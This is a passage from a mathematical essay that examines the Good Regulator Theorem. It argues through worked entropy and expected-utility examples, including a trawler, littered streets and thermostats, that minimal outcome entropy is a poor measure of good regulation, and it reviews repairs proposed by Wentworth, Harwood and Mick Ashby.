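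John Wentworth noticed this difficulty in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*. He had proved a version of the theorem for expected utility but wasn't sure whether it also held for minimum entropy, because a decision about one input could change the best decision about others. He compared this to problems of embedded agency, in which an agent must reason about a world that includes its own behaviour. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood explains that several low-entropy distributions can combine into one with high entropy, but argues that this obstacle to a proof can be overcome.

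The trawler is a simple case of such a combination. A captain who always fishes is certain to catch cod when there are cod in the water and herring when there are herring, so the outcome has zero entropy within each state. Over all his trips, the entropy is 1 bit. Any deterministic policy gives zero entropy within each state, so all of its outcome entropy comes from differences between states. H(Z) then equals the information that the outcome carries about the state. Someone who sees the captain's catch can tell which fish were in the water, but couldn't tell from an empty hold.

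Minimising entropy therefore means making the outcome reveal as little as possible about the conditions that produced it. This is a sensible aim for heating a house, because people don't want the temperature of the living room to depend on the weather outside. It is a poor aim for a trawler, or for any regulator that ought to produce different results in different conditions.

Moss overlooks this feature of entropy when he restates the theorem in terms of decision theory. He treats minimising entropy as a special case of choosing the best action separately for each state. But once the state is known, every action leads to a single outcome, so the entropy is always zero and all actions would be equally good on his version. His restatement works for goal sets and utilities, but not for entropy, the measure that Conant and Ashby use.

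The dependence between states also affects what happens when someone improves a regulator gradually. In the city with the littered streets, cleaning works in nine states, and a regulator can clean in any number of them, from none to all nine.

| States in which the regulator cleans | Chance of clean streets | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.722 bits |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.971 bits |
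| 5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.971 bits |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.722 bits |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |

A regulator that cleans in two of these nine states can lower its entropy by cleaning less, while one that cleans in eight can lower it by cleaning more. Once it cleans in all nine, any small change raises its entropy. An engineer who kept making small changes that reduced entropy would therefore end up with permanent litter if the streets were clean less than half the time at the start, and with streets as clean as possible if they were clean more than half the time.

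Conant and Ashby suggest that a model may simply develop as people improve a regulator. In this example, gradual improvement might well stop at the policy everyone wants, which softens the objection a little. But by their definition, only the policy that results in permanent litter is optimal.

### What the counterexamples refute

The theorem's conclusion is true in all of these examples. The idle street cleaner, the captain in port, the tower that uses the cracked runway and the thermostats that tie each take only one action in each state. To refute the proof, a critic would need a simplest optimal regulator that took more than one action in the same state.

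Even the theorem's harshest critics tend to accept this. Moss thought the 1970 paper was among the worst he had ever skimmed, but he called its main theorem "correct but trivial". His verdict is weak evidence for the original proof, because he admits he didn't examine it and his own argument doesn't apply to entropy. Harwood's verdict is stronger evidence, because he worked through the lemma step by step in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* and found the result sound.

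The counterexamples show that minimal entropy is not a reliable test of whether a regulator is good. The thermostats and the littered streets show that a regulator can pass the test and still be useless, and a good regulator can also fail it. The room that varies between 19 °C and 25 °C suggested this second problem, but a better thermostat could presumably hold that room at a single temperature and achieve both minimal entropy and a good outcome. The trawler's captain cannot achieve both, because the only policy that brings home fish on every trip has an entropy of 1 bit, which is above the minimum.

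Conant and Ashby were free to define successful regulation as they liked, but their title refers to "every good regulator", and their advice to designers and their claims about the brain depend on the ordinary meaning of "good". The captain who always fishes is a good regulator in that ordinary sense but isn't optimal by their definition, so the proof has no bearing on whether he must be a model of anything. For the theorem to cover him, a defender has to count all good catches as the same outcome or replace entropy with a measure that includes the captain's goal.

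## Replies that keep entropy as the measure of success

Several people have defended the entropy criterion against the thermostat and littered-street counterexamples, mostly in short comments under Wentworth's and Harwood's posts. One reply concerns what "good" means. The others connect low entropy with getting what one wants, and simple arithmetic is enough to check how far each connection holds.

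### "Good" in the sense of regular

A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* answered the complaint about the littered streets by arguing that the word "regulator" means something that keeps its output regular, so a good one does this well whether or not anybody likes the output. The commenter added that Conant and Ashby openly choose H(Z) from several possible criteria and never claim that reducing entropy increases utility.

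Harwood gives a similar reply in the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*. He reads "regulator" loosely, as something that restricts the range of outcomes, and suggests that "Good Entropy-Reducer Theorem" might have been a better name. But he thinks it is too late to rename the theorem 55 years after its publication.

This is a fair account of the proof. But Conant and Ashby define a "good regulator" in terms of the goal set a few paragraphs before they introduce entropy, so the phrase in the title already had a meaning other than "regular".

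The reply works less well for the paper's conclusion about the brain as a "regulator for survival", because death can make an animal's outcome very predictable. Conant and Ashby's example of a body that regulates itself is a cow, which keeps its blood temperature nearly constant. A living cow's temperature still varies slightly over the day, whereas a carcass in a cold store stays at 4 °C. If Z is the temperature in tenths of a degree, its entropy is zero for the carcass but positive for the living cow.

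Their comparison between the brain and the heart has the same problem. If engineers judged a heart only by how predictable its output was, a stopped heart would get a perfect score even though it pumps no blood.

A defender could reply that low entropy does indicate success in evolved animals, because animals whose predictable outcome was death have left no descendants. But evolution selects for survival and reproduction, which can favor higher entropy. An animal that forages and survives nine winters in ten will leave more descendants than one that stays in its den and is certain to starve, although the second has the lower outcome entropy.

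It is more consistent to keep the theorem as a result about predictability and drop the claim about survival. Harwood seems content with this. He says he is interested in the theorem for what it might reveal about agents and optimisation in general, and that he isn't trying to build better thermostats.

### When success requires low entropy

Harwood also defends entropy on its merits. He writes that reducing it is "often a necessary (but not sufficient) condition for achieving goals", and illustrates this with the pair of thermostats that both average 25 °C. Because he concedes that low entropy isn't sufficient, the thermostat that holds a narrow band around 40 °C doesn't refute him. How often low entropy is necessary depends on how many outcomes are acceptable and how reliably the regulator can reach them.

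Suppose first that a regulator always succeeds and that k different outcomes count as success. All the probability then lies on those k outcomes, and entropy is highest when they are equally likely, so

H(Z) ≤ log₂ k.

If only one outcome is acceptable, k = 1 and guaranteed success requires minimal entropy, H(Z) = 0, as assumed in the 1970 definition.

When more than one outcome is acceptable, success only sets an upper limit on entropy, and that limit can be high. A thermometer that shows whole degrees from −25 °C to 75 °C has 101 possible readings and a maximum entropy of 6.66 bits. If the room has to stay between 19 °C and 25 °C, the limit is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits, so success rules out most of the possible spread. If every reading except the two extremes is acceptable, the limit is 6.63 bits, and success requires almost no reduction in entropy.

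The same issue came up in the comments on Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). A commenter imagined a world that takes 100 bits to describe and a person who likes three quarters of its possible states. Confining the world to those states reduces the 100 bits only to about 99.6. Wentworth replied that this is the correct result, since such a person has a very large target and is easy to satisfy. That seems right, but it means that a goal requires low entropy only to the extent that it rules out possible states.

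A ceiling on entropy is also much weaker than what the theorem needs. The lemma applies only to regulators that minimize H(Z), and a regulator can succeed every time without doing so. For example, a thermostat that could hold the room at any temperature might toss a coin each morning to choose between 21 °C and 22 °C, both of which are acceptable. The outcome then has an entropy of 1 bit when it could have had none, and the thermostat's action isn't a function of the system's state, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

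When only one outcome is acceptable and the regulator always achieves it, the theorem applies, but the proof doesn't need entropy. If 25 °C is the only reading that ever occurs, then every action the regulator takes, in any state, must lead to 25 °C, which is enough to give the lemma.

Most regulators sometimes fail. Suppose that 25 °C is the only acceptable reading out of the 101 and that the thermostat achieves it with probability p. Entropy is lowest if all its failures end at the same wrong reading, and highest if they are spread evenly over the other 100. Writing h(p) for the entropy of a two-way outcome with probabilities p and 1 − p, the lowest value is h(p) and the highest is

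h(p) + (1 − p) log₂ 100.

| Chance of 25 °C | Lowest possible H(Z) | Highest possible H(Z) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.15 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 1.13 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 4.32 bits |
| 0 | 0 bits | 6.64 bits |

The top of the table supports Harwood. A thermostat that is right 99% of the time must have low entropy, however its failures are distributed. So if a thermostat's entropy is high, we can conclude that it is not doing its job.

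The bottom of the table doesn't support him. A thermostat that is never right can have any entropy from zero to 6.64 bits, and one that improves from never right to right half the time may become less predictable. Cleaning the littered streets, for example, raises the entropy from zero to 0.469 bits. More seriously, a treatment that saves four out of ten patients who would otherwise all die raises the entropy of the outcome from zero to 0.971 bits.

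Comparing only regulators with the same average, as Harwood's illustration does, does not help either. A room that is equally likely to be at 0 °C or 50 °C has the same average temperature as one that is equally likely to be at 24, 25 or 26 °C, but the first room has lower entropy.

Harwood's "often" is therefore accurate for regulators such as household thermostats, which nearly always succeed at a narrow task. It is least reliable for difficult tasks, where even the best policy fails much of the time.

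### Entropy as a part of utility

Harwood's other reason for caring about entropy is that reducing it can be seen as one "component" of maximising utility. Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* makes this idea precise using the theory of codes.

An efficient code gives short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things. Morse code, for example, has a single dot for "e" but four symbols for "q". If outcomes had probabilities q(z), the best code would use about −log₂ q(z) bits to describe outcome z. Normally q would be an estimate of how likely the outcomes are, but Wentworth chooses it by how desirable they are, so that wanted outcomes get short descriptions. In his example, q gives a high probability to there being a house on a site, so a world with a pile of lumber there takes longer to describe. A builder who turns the lumber into a house makes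 the description of the world shorter.

To convert a utility function u into such a code, let q(z) be proportional to 2 to the power u(z):

q(z) = 2^u(z) / C, where C = Σ 2^u(z).

Dividing by C makes the values of q add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives −log₂ q(z) = log₂ C − u(z), and averaging over the outcomes that a policy actually produces gives

E[−log₂ q(Z)] = log₂ C − E[u(Z)].

C is the same for every policy, so the policy with the shortest average description is the one with the highest expected utility. This requires C to be finite, which is always true when there are finitely many outcomes. If utility grows without limit, such as one unit per paperclip, C can be infinite. Wentworth then compares only the differences between description lengths.

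Entropy comes in when the average description length is split in two. Let P be the distribution of outcomes under the policy, with probabilities p(z). Then

E[−log₂ q(Z)] = −Σ p(z) log₂ q(z)

= −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z) + Σ p(z) log₂ [p(z)/q(z)]

= H(Z) + D(P‖q).

The second term, D(P‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes from P using a code designed for q. It is never negative, and is zero only if P and q are identical. The order of the two distributions matters, and Wentworth's post reverses them, as Leon Lang pointed out in a review underneath it.

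Suppose a thermostat can bring a room to 68 °F (20 °C) or 350 °F, and the owner's preferences give q = 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. The utilities then differ by log₂ 9, or about 3.17.

| Thermostat | H(Z) | D(P‖q) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 68 °F | 0 bits | 0.152 bits | 0.152 bits |
| Always 350 °F | 0 bits | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 68 °F nine times in ten, otherwise 350 °F | 0.469 bits | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |

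The total ranks the three thermostats as their owner would. The first two have the same entropy, so their totals differ only because of the divergence, the only term that contains q. The third thermostat matches q perfectly but is worse than the first, because q is only a way of writing down preferences, and the owner doesn't want the room to be at 350 °F one day in ten.

This explains exactly what the 1970 criterion leaves out but doesn't justify the omission, since a regulator that minimises one term can make the other arbitrarily large. For the trawler, suppose q is 0.45 for cod, 0.45 for herring and 0.1 for no fish. Always fishing has an entropy of 1 bit and a divergence of 0.152 bits, which total 1.152 bits. Staying in port has zero entropy but a divergence of 3.32 bits, so fishing has a much lower total despite its higher entropy.

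There is also a difficulty with calling entropy a component of utility at all. Combining the two formulas for the average description length gives

D(P‖q) = log₂ C − E[u(Z)] − H(Z).

The divergence contains the entropy with a minus sign, so the entropy cancels out when the two terms are added. Expected utility doesn't favour predictable outcomes in themselves. If two outcomes are equally valuable, a regulator gets the same expected utility from always producing one as from tossing a coin between them.

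Wentworth's post gives another example of how little the split between entropy and divergence means. Suppose an agent sets a variable by choosing between a coin flip (1 bit of entropy) and a die roll (2.58 bits). Wentworth suggests having both happen every time and including both results in the description of the world, so that the agent only chooses which result the variable copies. The total entropy is then 3.58 bits whatever the agent chooses, and only the divergence can vary. The agent faces the same choice as before, but the entropy term no longer matters because the description of the world has changed.

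Neuroscientists and philosophers have had a similar argument about the free energy principle, which says that organisms must avoid surprise, defined as minus the logarithm of a sensation's probability. Critics objected that an animal could best avoid surprise by finding a dark room and staying there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation among the three. Friston replies that surprise depends on the model that evolution and learning have built into the animal. A dark room has low entropy, but an animal whose model predicts a rich environment would find it very surprising, and only cave-dwellers would want to stay. In effect, he replaces H(Z) with E[−log₂ q(Z)], where q reflects what the animal needs. He also cites Conant and Ashby's theorem in support, although their proof minimises plain entropy,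 which he says is low in dark rooms. Thornton objects that if theorists may attribute any model they like to an animal, the hypothesis becomes true by definition. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an account of this kind makes little sense without an independent source of goals or desires. Anyone who rescues the entropy criterion by choosing a suitable q has to answer the same objection.

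Later work on the free energy principle reverses the sign of the entropy. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, propose that agents choose policies that minimise the divergence alone. By the rearranged formula, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility plus entropy, so an agent gains from varied outcomes. They think this may explain why people like variety in chocolate bars much more than in cars, since the differences in utility between chocolate bars are smaller. This rule would reward the trawler's captain for catching both cod and herring. It would also select the third thermostat in the table, which overheats the room one day in ten. Stronger preferences would make overheating rarer, at one day in 82 if the difference in utility were twice as large.

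So of two theories that start from the same identity, one penalizes entropy and the other rewards it. The identity is correct, but it gives no reason to prefer minimal entropy to expected utility.

### The entropy of another variable

Wentworth had a different answer for the commenter who raised the littered streets. He thinks minimising entropy is basically acceptable because the theorem barely restricts which variable's entropy the regulator minimises. A designer who dislikes the results of minimising Z's entropy can construct another variable, Z′, whose entropy is high when the outcome is bad.

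Wentworth defines Z′ as the record of a series of coin tosses. Let U be the utility of the outcome. If U has an upper limit, the designer can subtract a constant so that it is never above zero, without changing which outcomes are preferred. After each outcome, someone tosses coins with a total entropy of −U bits, using one fair coin for each whole bit and a biased coin for the remainder. An outcome with a utility of −2.469, for example, requires two fair coins and one that lands heads nine times in ten. Worse outcomes add more randomness to Z′, so avoiding them helps a regulator keep Z′ predictable.

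Wentworth concluded that minimising the entropy of Z′ is equivalent to maximising expected utility. A later commenter tried out the construction and found that it needs a correction. Suppose that Z′ records the outcome as well as the coin tosses. Its entropy is then the entropy of the outcome plus the average entropy of the tosses once the outcome is known:

H(Z′) = H(Z) + H(Z′|Z) = H(Z) − E[U].

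Wentworth wanted the second term. The first is the old outcome entropy, which can still change the result. In the city where cleaning works in nine states out of ten, let clean streets have utility 0 and litter utility −0.3.

| Policy | H(Z) | H(Z′) with litter at −0.3 | H(Z′) with litter at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean in every state | 0.469 bits | 0.469 + 0.03 = 0.499 bits | 0.469 + 0.3 = 0.769 bits |
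| Do nothing | 0 bits | 0.3 bits | 3 bits |

With litter at −0.3, cleaning has the better expected utility, −0.03 against −0.3, but idleness still has the lower entropy, so the plain construction fails. In the last column, all utilities are ten times as large and cleaning has the lower entropy. Multiplying utilities by ten only changes their unit and can't change which policy is better, so a criterion whose ranking depends on it is not equivalent to expected utility.

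Wentworth could reply that his Z′ consists only of the coin tosses and doesn't record the outcome separately. This helps in the example with 0 and −0.3, because each outcome leads to a single toss (of a coin that always lands heads, if the streets are clean), so the record doesn't always reveal the outcome. Cleaning scores about 0.05 bits and idleness 0.3, so cleaning wins. But the problem returns if the designer subtracts 0.8 from both utilities, which is supposed to make no difference. Clean streets, at −0.8, still lead to one toss, but litter, at −1.1, now leads to two. The number of tosses reveals the outcome, so the outcome's entropy counts again. Cleaning scores 1.30 bits and idleness 1.1, so the idle regulator wins again.

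The later commenter's correction is to base the coin tosses on an adjusted utility,

U′(z) = mU(z) − log₂ p(z) + c,

where m is a positive multiplier, c is a constant and p(z) is the probability of the outcome. The average of −log₂ p(z) is H(Z), so the unwanted entropy cancels:

H(Z′) = H(Z) − E[U′] = H(Z) − mE[U] − H(Z) − c = −mE[U] − c.

Minimising the entropy of Z′ is now equivalent to maximising expected utility. With litter at −0.3, m = 1 and c = −5, cleaning gives an entropy of 5.03 bits and idleness gives 5.3 bits. The difference of 0.27 equals the difference in their expected utilities.

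This is difficult because p(z) depends on what the regulator does. In this example, litter requires 1.98 bits of coin tosses if the regulator cleans in every state, but 5.3 bits if it does nothing. Whoever tosses the coins would have to know the regulator's policy in advance and change the rules whenever the policy changed. The commenter found it "a bit weird" that the utility depends on a probability that the regulator itself controls, and wondered whether the utility is well defined in every system.

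This approach fails when an outcome is rare enough. With these numbers, if the probability of clean streets fell below 1 in 32, the tosses for that outcome would need negative entropy, which is impossible. A larger constant lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it, because a regulator that is allowed to randomise can make an outcome arbitrarily rare.

It is simpler to leave p(z) out and choose a large enough multiplier. This always works if there are finitely many states, actions and outcomes. Let n be the number of outcomes, and let Z′ record the outcome together with tosses worth −mU bits, so that

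H(Z′) = H(Z) − mE[U].

Compare a deterministic policy that has the highest possible expected utility with another whose expected utility is lower by some gap g. The worse policy may have more predictable outcomes, but H(Z) always lies between 0 and log₂ n, so this can't reduce its score by more than log₂ n bits. Its lower utility adds mg bits. The better policy therefore has the lower H(Z′) whenever

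mg > log₂ n.

There are finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these gaps is the smallest. A multiplier that satisfies the condition for the smallest gap satisfies it for all the others.

Randomised policies need a separate argument, because their expected utility can fall short of the highest by an arbitrarily small amount. Every randomised policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. Mixing policies averages their expected utilities and makes the outcome entropy at least as high as the average of their entropies. A mixture therefore can't score lower than the lowest-scoring policy in it, and it can match the lowest score of any deterministic policy only if every policy in it has that score. When m is large enough, all deterministic policies with that score have the highest expected utility, so the mixture has it too.

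In the city, if litter has a utility of −0.3, the smallest gap is 0.03, between cleaning in nine states and cleaning in eight. With two outcomes, log₂ n is 1, so any multiplier above 33.3 is guaranteed to work, though in this example any multiplier above about 1.74 is enough. For the trawler, suppose any catch has a utility of 0 and an empty hold has a utility of −1. Always fishing then scores 1 bit and staying in port scores m bits, so the captain goes to sea once m is greater than 1.

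With a large multiplier, outcome entropy only breaks ties. Among policies with equally high expected utility, the regulator picks the one with the most predictable outcomes. This use of entropy seems much more sensible than the one in the 1970 paper, though some people might still prefer more varied outcomes.

The construction doesn't repair the 1970 proof as written, because the proof requires the state and the action to determine the outcome, and the coin tosses make Z′ random even when both are fixed. Wentworth accepted this in his exchange with the commenter about the streets (some versions of the theorem allow random outcomes). The commenter agreed that the construction should work without the assumption of a deterministic outcome, but maintained that Conant and Ashby should have explained how minimising entropy captures the ordinary idea of a good regulator.

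Wentworth's construction requires the designer to supply the goal. To construct Z′, the designer must first decide that litter should lead to more coin tossing than clean streets. If the designer swapped the two utilities, the same mathematics would produce a regulator that kept the streets full of litter. The construction also gives up entropy's advantage of working for outcomes without a scale, such as species of fish, because it needs a number for every species. A designer who has those numbers can maximise expected utility directly, without tossing any coins.

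## Replies that put a goal into the theorem

The simplest repair is to return to the goal set G, which Conant and Ashby defined and then replaced with entropy. Their conclusion that a regulator can be deterministic still holds, and the proof is shorter.

### Back to the goal set

Suppose that a regulator's policy always leads to an outcome in G. In any state that can occur, every action the regulator sometimes takes must lead to G, because otherwise it would sometimes fail. If the regulator instead picks one of those actions for each state and always takes it there, the new policy is deterministic and still always leads to G.

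Unlike the 1970 lemma, this argument covers the thermostat that tosses a coin each morning to choose between 21 °C and 22 °C. The thermostat would be just as successful without the coin.

Few regulators succeed every time, so the probability of a good outcome is a more useful measure. Let g(r, s) be the probability that action r in state s leads to an outcome in G. Then

P(Z in G) = Σₛ P(s) Σᵣ P(r|s) g(r, s).

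For each state, the inner sum averages g over the actions, weighted by how often the regulator takes each one. This average can't exceed the highest g available in that state, so a regulator that always takes the action with the highest g does at least as well as any regulator that mixes actions.

This works because the formula is linear in the policy, so mixing two policies averages their scores. Expected utility is also linear in the policy. Its formula has v(r, s), the average utility of the outcomes that action r produces in state s, in place of g(r, s). The probability of reaching G is the special case in which good outcomes have a utility of 1 and all others a utility of 0. Conant and Ashby's root-mean-square criterion is another special case if the deviations are from a fixed target, because minimising the average squared error is the same as maximising expected utility when utility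 is minus the squared error.

So the conclusion about determinism doesn't depend on entropy. It also doesn't depend on assuming that there is a single optimal outcome distribution, or that the state and the action determine the outcome, because g can take any value between 0 and 1.

Some measures of success require randomness. Under Schwartenbeck and colleagues' rule, for example, a thermostat should overheat the room one day in ten, which a deterministic thermostat can't do if the system has only one state.

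A goal set changes which regulators count as good. The table applies both measures to three of the counterexamples. In the airport example, 50% of the traffic is landplanes and 30% is seaplanes.

| Example | Policy with minimal entropy | Its chance of a good outcome | Policy most likely to reach G | Its chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Littered streets | Do nothing | 0 | Clean in every state | 0.9 |
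| Trawler | Stay in port | 0 | Always fish | 1 |
| Cracked runway | Send amphibious aircraft to the runway | 0.3 | Send them to the lake | 0.5 |

Conant and Ashby came close to basing their claim about models on the goal set. While looking for a definition of "model", they remarked that the goal-set condition "evidently implies some '-morphic' relation" between the regulator and the system. The relation is loose, since each system state has a set of acceptable actions and the regulator has to choose one of them. They didn't develop the idea, and their theorem doesn't use it.

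Someone still has to choose the good set G. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this and treat G as something an observer imposes. For a robot, G may be part of the designer's specification, and for an animal, it may represent a biologist's hypothesis about evolutionary history. G can also include the regulator's own condition, such as an animal's body temperature.

Virgo and colleagues define success for a process that continues over time. A regulator is good if the good set contains some collection of joint states of regulator and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. This is a lenient test, because one suitable starting point is enough. A broken thermostat in a perfectly insulated room at 21 °C would pass. Their theorem concerns the beliefs that an observer can attribute to a regulator. It isn't another proof of the 1970 conclusion, because it assumes from the start that the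 regulator is deterministic.

### Wentworth's version with partial knowledge

In the goal-set argument, as in the 1970 proof, the regulator responds to the complete system state. In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth instead gives the regulator an observation, X, which may reveal only part of the state. He also replaces entropy with expected utility, but he presents this as a choice more familiar to his readers, not as a correction.

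The regulator's policy is now P(R|X), and its expected utility is

Σₓ P(x) Σᵣ P(r|x) Σₛ P(s|x) v(r, s).

The last sum is the value of an action averaged over the system's possible states, given the observation. It depends on the observation only through the posterior distribution P(S|x), so if two observations give the same posterior, the same actions are best for the regulator after either one.

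If several actions tie for best, a regulator could take one after the first observation and another after the second without doing any worse. Wentworth counts this as unnecessary complexity, like the harmless coin tosses in the 1970 paper. He concludes that the simplest optimal regulator chooses its action as a function of P(S|X). When the observation reveals the state exactly, the posterior puts all its probability on that state, and the action is again a function of S.

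In an invented example, a controller decides each evening whether to heat a house overnight. It can't tell whether the night will be cold, but it can see whether the evening is clear, windy or cloudy. The chance of a cold night is 0.8 after a clear or windy evening and 0.3 after a cloudy one. With the heating on, the house is comfortable on a cold night and stuffy on a mild one. With the heating off, it is freezing on a cold night and comfortable on a mild one.

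Suppose a comfortable house has a utility of 10, a stuffy one 4 and a freezing one 0. After a clear evening, heating has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, compared with 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2 for leaving it off. The table also includes an owner who minds stuffiness less and gives a stuffy house a utility of 6.

| Evening | Chance of a cold night | Heating on, stuffy house worth 4 | Heating on, stuffy house worth 6 | Heating off |
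|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Windy | 0.8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 2 |
| Cloudy | 0.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 7 |

Clear and windy evenings look different, but they have the same posterior, so their rows are identical and the best action is always the same for both. Cloudy evenings have a different posterior, but the best action may still be the same. The first owner's controller leaves the heating off on cloudy evenings, because 7 is more than 5.8. The second owner's controller heats the house every evening, because 7.2 is more than 7.

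So equal posteriors lead to equal actions, but unequal posteriors may lead to equal actions too. A visitor who found the second owner's heating on couldn't tell whether the chance of a cold night was 0.8 or 0.3. (Wentworth has a further version, in which the regulator must store information for later, that is meant to close this gap.)

The simplicity requirement matters only when actions tie. For the first owner, they tie if the chance of a cold night is 0.375, because both actions are then worth 6.25. If a cold night had that chance after both clear and windy evenings, a controller that heated only after clear ones would be optimal but needlessly complex.

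This kind of simplicity is still a weak requirement. It excludes the hunter who chooses his barrel by a faint breeze, since the breeze doesn't change the posterior for the bird. But it allows the hunter who chooses by whether the bird's angle is odd or even, because each angle he can see is a separate state with its own posterior.

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that results of this kind are close to trivial. Its main objection is that a regulator can maximise expected utility using a model of the utility, without the posterior. The heating controller, for example, could learn from many winters that after clear evenings, heating tends to score 8.8 and leaving the heating off tends to score 2. It would then choose correctly without storing an estimate of how likely a cold night was. A commenter who mentions "my own version" of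 the theorem, presumably Wentworth, endorses the criticism of the original and "at least somewhat" endorses it for that version.

The objection limits what anyone can infer from Wentworth's result about what is inside the controller, but it doesn't refute the result. The result describes only the controller's choices, and a controller that has learned the scores makes the same choices as one that calculates the posterior.

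Wentworth's version adds a goal and makes the regulator's observations more realistic. Once someone supplies the utilities, it ranks the counterexamples as most people would. The utilities have to be numbers, whereas a goal set needs only a list of good outcomes. That list is enough if the designer cares only whether an outcome is good, not how good or bad it is.

### Harwood's version with entropy

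In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood tries to settle Wentworth's doubt about minimum entropy, where choices after different observations affect one another. His regulator sees only X, as Wentworth's does, and the outcome Z may be random even when the state and the action are fixed. He proves that if the regulator minimises H(Z) without unnecessary complexity, its action is a function of P(S|X).

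The proof starts with a regulator that, after some observation x, sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂. Keep the rest of its policy fixed. Let A be the overall distribution of outcomes if the regulator always took r₁ after x, and B the distribution if it always took r₂. If it takes r₁ in a fraction w of those cases and r₂ in the rest, the outcomes have the distribution wA + (1 − w)B. Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts:

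H(wA + (1 − w)B) ≥ wH(A) + (1 − w)H(B).

When w is strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only if A and B are the same distribution. There are four cases.

- If A has the lower entropy, the regulator does best by always taking r₁.
- If B has the lower entropy, it does best by always taking r₂.
- If the entropies are equal but the distributions differ, either action alone is better than any mixture.
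- If the distributions are the same, mixing does no harm, but it is unnecessary complexity.

So the simplest optimal regulator never chooses its action at random. For the same reason, Wentworth's worry doesn't block the proof. The best action after x may well depend on what the regulator does after every other observation, but whatever it does there, choosing at random after x can't lower the entropy. The best policy is still a function, though the dependence makes that function harder to find.

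Harwood deals with equal posteriors by a similar argument. Suppose that clear and windy evenings are equally common, and that the controller heats the house after clear evenings but not after windy ones. Since both kinds of evening have the same chance of a cold night, the outcomes have the same probabilities as if the controller tossed a coin each time to decide whether to heat. Concavity then implies that either always heating or never heating after those evenings would give a lower entropy, unless both actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes, in which case the controller doesn't need to treat the evenings differently.

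Harwood's version also covers random outcomes, which Wentworth conceded the 1970 proof could not handle. Harwood's post originally said that Z had to be a function of S and R, but he later noticed that the proof didn't need this. The extension is smaller than it looks, because a theorem that allows partial observation can already handle random outcomes. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that an analyst can always move the source of randomness into the system state, as long as the regulator isn't required to see the whole state.

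Harwood's theorem therefore applies to Wentworth's coin-toss construction, which adds randomness to bad outcomes so that a regulator avoids them by minimising entropy. The rules for the tosses must not depend on the regulator's policy, because the proof compares policies with those rules held fixed. This condition excludes the corrected utilities that contain p(z), but not the simpler method with a large multiplier. A designer could therefore bring a goal into Harwood's theorem, although the expected-utility version reaches the same conclusion more directly.

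Without such an addition, the objection about bad outcomes still applies. Suppose, for example, that half of all evenings are cloudy, a quarter clear and a quarter windy, and that the boiler fails to start on one in ten of the nights when the controller turns it on. The controller can't predict these failures.

| Policy | Comfortable | Stuffy | Freezing | H(Z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat every evening | 0.54 | 0.405 | 0.055 | 1.24 bits |
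| Heat unless it is cloudy | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 1.11 bits |
| Heat after clear evenings only | 0.585 | 0.045 | 0.37 | 1.18 bits |
| Never heat | 0.45 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.99 bits |

No policy has a lower entropy than never heating, so Harwood's good regulator leaves the house freezing on 55% of nights. The third row illustrates the argument about equal posteriors. Its entropy is higher than that of both the second row, where the controller heats after both clear and windy evenings, and the last row, where it heats after neither.

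When a commenter asked Harwood for a practical example of the setup, he answered that it was a toy model and that he had wanted to tie up the loose end in Wentworth's post. His theorem does that. It removes three of the 1970 theorem's assumptions (full observation, determined outcomes and a single optimal outcome distribution) but keeps the definition of success that caused the trouble.

### The ethical regulator theorem

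Mick Ashby, a computer scientist and W. Ross Ashby's grandson, responded to the ambiguity of "good" in another way. He came to the subject while building an online edition of his grandfather's journal, according to the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Ethical Systems & Ethical Cybernetics*. In *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), he grants that a regulator can be good at regulating without being ethically good. He calls the first quality "effective" and the second "ethical", and reserves "good" for regulators that are both.

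According to his ethical regulator theorem, nine requisites are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be effective and ethical. He intends it to apply to people, machines, companies and governments.

| Requisite | What the regulator needs | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Goals in an unambiguous order of priority | Effectiveness |
| Truth | Reliable information about the past and present | Effectiveness |
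| Variety | A sufficient range of possible actions | Effectiveness |
| Predictability | Models accurate enough to rank actions by their effects | Effectiveness |
| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best actions | Effectiveness |
| Influence | A way for its actions to affect the system | Effectiveness |
| Ethics | Rules in an unambiguous order of priority, which override its goals | Ethical behaviour |
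| Integrity | Protection of all its parts against tampering and rule-breaking | Ethical behaviour |
| Transparency | Evidence that can later prove it acted ethically | Ethical behaviour |

The first requisite adds the goal that the entropy criterion lacks. A trawler captain whose purpose is to catch fish isn't effective if he stays in port, even though his hold will predictably be empty.

Two of the other requisites come from earlier cybernetics. Variety is the law of requisite variety, and Mick Ashby describes predictability as "nothing other than the good regulator theorem". The link between predictability and the theorem is doubtful. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, he says that the 1970 theorem proved that every effective regulator must be a model, and adds that an effective regulator need not be optimal. But the 1970 proof covers only regulators with exactly minimal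 entropy and doesn't show that they can predict anything, so it can't establish that a merely effective regulator needs a predictive model.

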